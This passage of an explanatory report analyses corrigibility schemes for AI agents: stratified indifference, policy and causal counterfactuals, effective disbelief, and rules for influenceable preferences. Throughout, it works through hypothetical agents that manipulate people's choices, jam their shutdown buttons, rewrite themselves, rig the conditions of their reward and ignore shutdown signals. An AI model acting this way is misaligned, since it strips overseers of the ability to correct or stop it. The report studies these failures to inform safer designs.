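people choose v:  0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5      = 0.55
average:          0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55   = 0.325
```

Without any compensation, the AI would make people choose v and score 0.55. The designers could prevent this with a payment that holds the weights of the two goals at one-half each, whatever the AI does to the real odds. However, the AI can then arrange for people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. In the worlds where they choose u, the ticket has always won, so u is worth 1:

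```
0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
```

It works even worse to set the payment so that v is worth as much to the AI as u, because the trick then brings the AI 1 whether the ticket wins or loses. Measured by the goal that people end up with, the AI averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and it could have got the same by making them choose v every time. The other 0.45 comes from the payment.

### Sorting outcomes by what the default would have led to

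Armstrong's remedy is stratified indifference. In his first version, the AI sorts the possible outcomes into groups by the values u and v would have reached under the default. For each group, it calculates how likely people would have been to choose u, and it keeps that probability as the weight on u whatever it actually does. In the lottery, the default is to leave people alone.

| (u, v) under the default | Probability | Weight on u | (u, v) with the trick | Score with the trick |
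|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5): the ticket loses | 90% | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.5): it wins and people choose u | 5% | 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0, 1): it wins and people choose v | 5% | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |

```
default:  0.9 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 1    = 0.325
trick:    0.9 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5  = 0.3
```

The AI therefore rejects the trick. The loss comes from the group in the last row of the table, where people would have chosen v and the AI would have spent its winnings on v. The trick makes these people choose u, so the AI spends its winnings on u instead. But it still scores itself on v, which stays at 0.5.

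Stratification doesn't stop the AI from making real improvements. Suppose an action raises u to 1 in every case, leaves v at 0.5, and separately cuts the chance that people choose u to 10%. As in the lottery trick, people choose u 10% of the time, u is 1 when they do, and v is 0.5 when they don't. But here u is 1 even when people choose v, so the stratified AI values the action at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and takes it.

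Armstrong originally blamed the lottery trick on "causal" counterfactuals. A commenter, jessicata, objected that only the evidential version, which conditions on people's choice, has this problem. Armstrong admitted that he had misunderstood the term and removed the claim. The objection is right because if the AI fixes people's choice directly in its calculations, instead of conditioning on it, the ticket still has a 10% chance of winning whichever goal they choose. The trick is then worth 0.325, the same as leaving them alone.

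The revised version no longer sorts outcomes by their values. It uses people's choice under the default directly:

```
score(a) = P(u chosen under the default) × E[u if the AI does a | u chosen under the default]
         + P(v chosen under the default) × E[v if the AI does a | v chosen under the default]
```

To calculate the first line, the AI supposes that it followed the default and that people chose u. It keeps what this implies about facts it can't influence, then changes its action to a and calculates how much u it would get. In the lottery, the trick leaves the average for u at 0.1 and lowers the average for v from 0.55 to 0.5, so the score is again 0.3.

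Since setting the choice by hand already defeats the trick, stratification needs some other advantage to be worth the trouble. It has one, because it preserves the link between people's choice and their reasons. Take the factory where people press the button only after a fault. The agent that set the button by hand bought a dust cover, which is useless in a shutdown caused by a fault, and left out the cooling valve. Suppose faults occur in 5% of runs and the default is to run the factory normally. A stratified agent counts U_S only in the runs with a fault and U_N only in the others:

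```
valve:  −1 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.05 = 1.55
cover:  −1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05  = −0.95
```

It buys the valve and leaves out the cover.

### When people react to what the agent does

Stratification also passes the test of the coin and the arm. If the default is to watch the coin and nobody would press the button, only U_N counts, and installing the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. Suppose instead that someone has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads. The 2015 agent would give up as much as 5 points to remove it. The stratified agent leaves it in place. Heads counts towards U_S whether or not the agent removes the arm, and the agent earns its 3 points there only if it shuts down.

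But people often press a shutdown button because of something the agent has done. As jessicata pointed out, they probably wouldn't shut down an AI that did nothing, so if doing nothing is the default, the weight on U_S is close to zero.

In the factory example from the start of the report, there is a 50% chance that people press the shutdown button if the agent just works. Jamming the button cuts that chance to 10% but lowers output from 100 to 95. Suppose a shutdown scores 0 on U_N and 20 on U_S. If the default is to do nothing, nobody would have pressed the button, so the agent counts only U_N. If the default is to just work, the agent counts U_S in the half of worlds where people would have pressed it.

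| First action | Score if the default is to do nothing | Score if the default is to just work |
|---|---|---|
| Just work | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 |
| Jam the button | 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 4 = 49.5 |

(The 4 is there because jamming stops four presses out of five, so the agent shuts down in only a fifth of the worlds where it should.)

If the default is to do nothing, the agent jams its shutdown button, just as it would without any safeguard. It leaves the button alone if the default is to work.

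Besides jamming, the agent could change itself so that it no longer switches goals after a press. Armstrong concedes that the agent isn't "reflectively stable", meaning that it would want to rewrite itself. As long as it controls how its future self behaves, it doesn't care what people actually choose, and it has no particular wish to keep the mechanism they use to choose.

In jessicata's illustration, people are either patient or impatient. Impatient people would shut down even an idle AI, and patient people wouldn't. The AI treats a press of the shutdown button only as evidence of which kind of people it is dealing with. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people are impatient. Impatient people always press the button, and patient people press it half the time, because of something the AI has done. After a press, the chance that they are impatient is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one-third.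 If carrying on is worth as much to patient people's goal as shutting down is to impatient people's, the AI carries on, because people are still more likely to be patient. jessicata concluded that the AI would sometimes ignore the shutdown signal, and Armstrong agreed.

He restated the idea in *Simplified explanation of stratification*. People have written the AI's true goal on a piece of paper, which the AI will read in an hour. The AI could overwrite it with an easier goal, but it would gain nothing, because it scores itself by the goal that would have been on the paper if the AI had done nothing. If people rewrite the paper, the new text counts unless they did so because they saw the AI behaving badly.

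To fix this, the AI would have to distinguish people who learn from its behaviour from people it has manipulated. Armstrong suspects that a causal diagram alone can't show the difference, since in both cases the AI's action changes what people write. One commenter suggested that the AI is teaching people if it brings them sooner to the belief about the right goal that they would eventually have settled on without it. But this leaves out the case Armstrong had in mind, where people see what the AI does and settle on a different and better answer, as the press does after a nasty surprise.

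### The robot that gave everyone a wristband

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the second repair in the same paper as the corrective reward and illustrate it with the same concert robot. The robot gives out wristbands at the door, where humans check 1% of guests, and later serves drinks. It also loses 1 point for serving a guest who has no wristband. It can ask guests for ID, which settles their age, but it loses 1 point each time it asks.

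With half the guests adults and looks misleading a third of the time, the robot sells drinks to half of them if it judges by looks, and to all but 1 in 200 if it gives everyone a wristband:

```
judge by looks:       −1/300 + 1/2     = 149/300
wristbands for all:   −1/200 + 199/200 = 99/100
```

The robot creates the condition for its later reward by giving everyone a wristband, as an agent does when it arranges for people to choose the goal that will yield the most reward.

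Under the policy counterfactual, the robot's reward depends on whether a guest would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID, not on whether the guest actually has one. Adults would have one and minors would not, and nothing the robot does at the door can change that. The robot therefore gains 1 point for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor.

| Per guest | Judge by looks | Wristbands and drinks for all |
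|---|---|---|
| Adults served | +0.335 | +0.5 |
| Minors served | −0.165 | −0.495 |
| Mistakes caught at the door | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| Total | 1/6 | 0 |

The robot goes back to judging by looks, and it serves the guests it believes are adults.

If the robot actually followed the default of always asking for ID, it would average −1 per guest in the paper's model, because it would lose a point each time it asked and then serve drinks at random. This does no harm, since the robot only imagines following the default. *Simplified explanation of stratification* makes the same point with a default in which the AI takes people apart to learn their preferences. If it's clear that people would turn out to prefer not to be taken apart, the AI leaves them intact and tries to deduce what it would have found.

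The default can therefore be very different from inaction. *Stratified learning and action* suggests an obsessive study of human values as the default. The AI would pursue the values it would have arrived at if it had done nothing but study, so it would have no reason to slant its research towards values that are easy to satisfy.

### Giving the real wristband its authority back

Under the policy counterfactual, a wristband is only a clue to a guest's age. Suppose a supervisor takes a wristband from an adult because the robot has served him too much alcohol. Under the default policy, he would have drunk less and kept the wristband, so the robot continues to serve him. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method isn't useful if people want control over the agent "in the actual world and not a counterfactual one".

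They designed the causal counterfactual for that purpose, and it relies on the 1% of guests whom humans check. The robot gains 1 point for serving an adult whom a human has checked and loses 1 for serving a minor whom a human has checked. Other drinks don't count. Humans correct any mistake they find, so among the guests they check, every adult has a wristband and no minor does, whatever the robot did at the door. Handing out extra wristbands brings in no extra points:

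```
judge by looks:       −1/300 + 1/200 = 1/600
wristbands for all:   −1/200 + 1/200 = 0
```

At the bar, the robot usually can't tell which guests a human has checked. A guest with a wristband may be a checked adult but can't be a checked minor, so serving that guest can only gain points, while serving a guest without a wristband can only lose points. A human is unlikely to have checked any particular guest, but even this small chance is enough to make the robot serve only guests with wristbands.

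To work in general, the method needs a pair of stand-in events, one for each decision people might make. Armstrong and O'Rourke require both to be unriggable, meaning that the agent's actions can't change their expected probability, and independent of the rewards attached to them. At least one must always remain possible. If the robot saw the human checkers go home early, no drink would be worth anything to it, and it would have no reason to respect wristbands. This can't happen in the model because the robot never learns that a check hasn't happened.

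The method is also hard to use for shutdown because a stand-in event can't be more likely than the lowest probability to which the agent could push the real decision. If the agent can jam its button completely, it can push the probability of a press to zero, so no event can stand in for a press. The designers would need something like the die in Taylor's design, which sometimes forces the button down and sometimes holds it up. But the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can tamper with the die or jam the button so that the die can't move it.

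### Acting as if a human always checks

Armstrong and O'Rourke can get the same behaviour at the door by making the robot act as if a human will check every guest. This is effective disbelief, because the robot disregards the possibility that nobody checks. Their Theorem 13 states when disbelief of this kind amounts to an ordinary change of reward. Let Z be the event to disregard and R the agent's reward, and compare an agent that acts as if Z were impossible with one that simply gets a fixed reward c whenever Z happens. The second agent values an action at

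```
P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × E[R | not Z]
```

If P(Z) is the same for every action, this is E[R | not Z] times a positive number, plus a constant. Neither changes which action scores highest, so the two agents behave identically. At the concert, Z is the absence of a human check, which has a probability of 99% whatever the robot does. Acting as if a human always checks, it gets

```
judge by looks:       1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6
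wristbands for all:   1/2 − 1/2 = 0
ask everyone for ID:  1/2 − 1   = −1/2
```

The arm breaks the theorem's condition. Let Z be a press of the shutdown button:

| First action | Chance of a press | Value if a press seems impossible | Value with a fixed reward c after a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 50% | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |

The agent that disregards presses always builds the arm. The agent with a fixed reward builds it only if c is positive, and would give up reward to avoid a press if c were negative. The two agents assign the arm the same value only when c is 10, which is the total the 2015 formula gives on tails once the arm is built.

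Theorem 13 shows only that two agents behave alike, not that disbelief is safe whenever the event is unriggable. The agent that attaches a button-pressing device to one of two fair coins meets the theorem's condition and still manages the news. An agent with a fixed reward makes the same choice, because it values the device at 0.5c + 5 on the coin that U_N depends on and at 0.5c + 2.5 on the other.

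The concert robot avoids this because humans choose at random which guests to check. If the robot could steer the humans towards guests whose age it was sure of, they would still check 1% of guests but would find hardly any mistakes.

### Who picks the default?

Armstrong and colleagues later showed that a default can turn any process for learning a goal into one the agent can't influence. In their example, an agent whose goal is whatever message someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't affect that goal. If its goal is whatever message the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. But if its goal is whatever message the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, writing a message won't change the goal.

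Besides protecting an answer, the default can determine which answer counts. In the grid world where a child asks a parent about careers, Armstrong and colleagues made going to the mother the default, so her answer counted as correct. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent with this default goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. If the designers had made going to the father the default, "doctor" would have been correct, and the same trip would have scored −0.1. The method provides no way to decide which parent is right.

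The choice of default is therefore hard to revise once the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues accept that their approach requires designers to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including even the definitions of "asking" and "parent".

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines a similar rule for AI systems that can change what people want. The rule judges an action by the preferences people would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing. It works in the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if the AI turned him into a believer. Bob wouldn't become a believer without the AI, so an AI that follows the rule doesn't turn him into one.

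This rule works badly for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate the life once he had it. Without the AI he would keep his ambition, so the AI scores itself by that ambition, pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable. An AI following the rule also gets no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, which might be the whole point of a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the AI to alter the course of people's preferences at all, but in most of their examples the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. They find flaws in all eight rules they compare.

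For a shutdown button, I think the loss of actual control is the more serious drawback. An agent can stop at all the right moments without obeying anyone. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user asks, yet still shuts down whenever it should because it has worked out what the user really wants. They call such a system "shutdown aligned" and distinguish this from following instructions. An agent that acts on what people would have decided relies on the same kind of inference. If it infers wrongly, pressing the button won't necessarily correct it, because the agent may treat the press as a reaction to its own behaviour and carry on.
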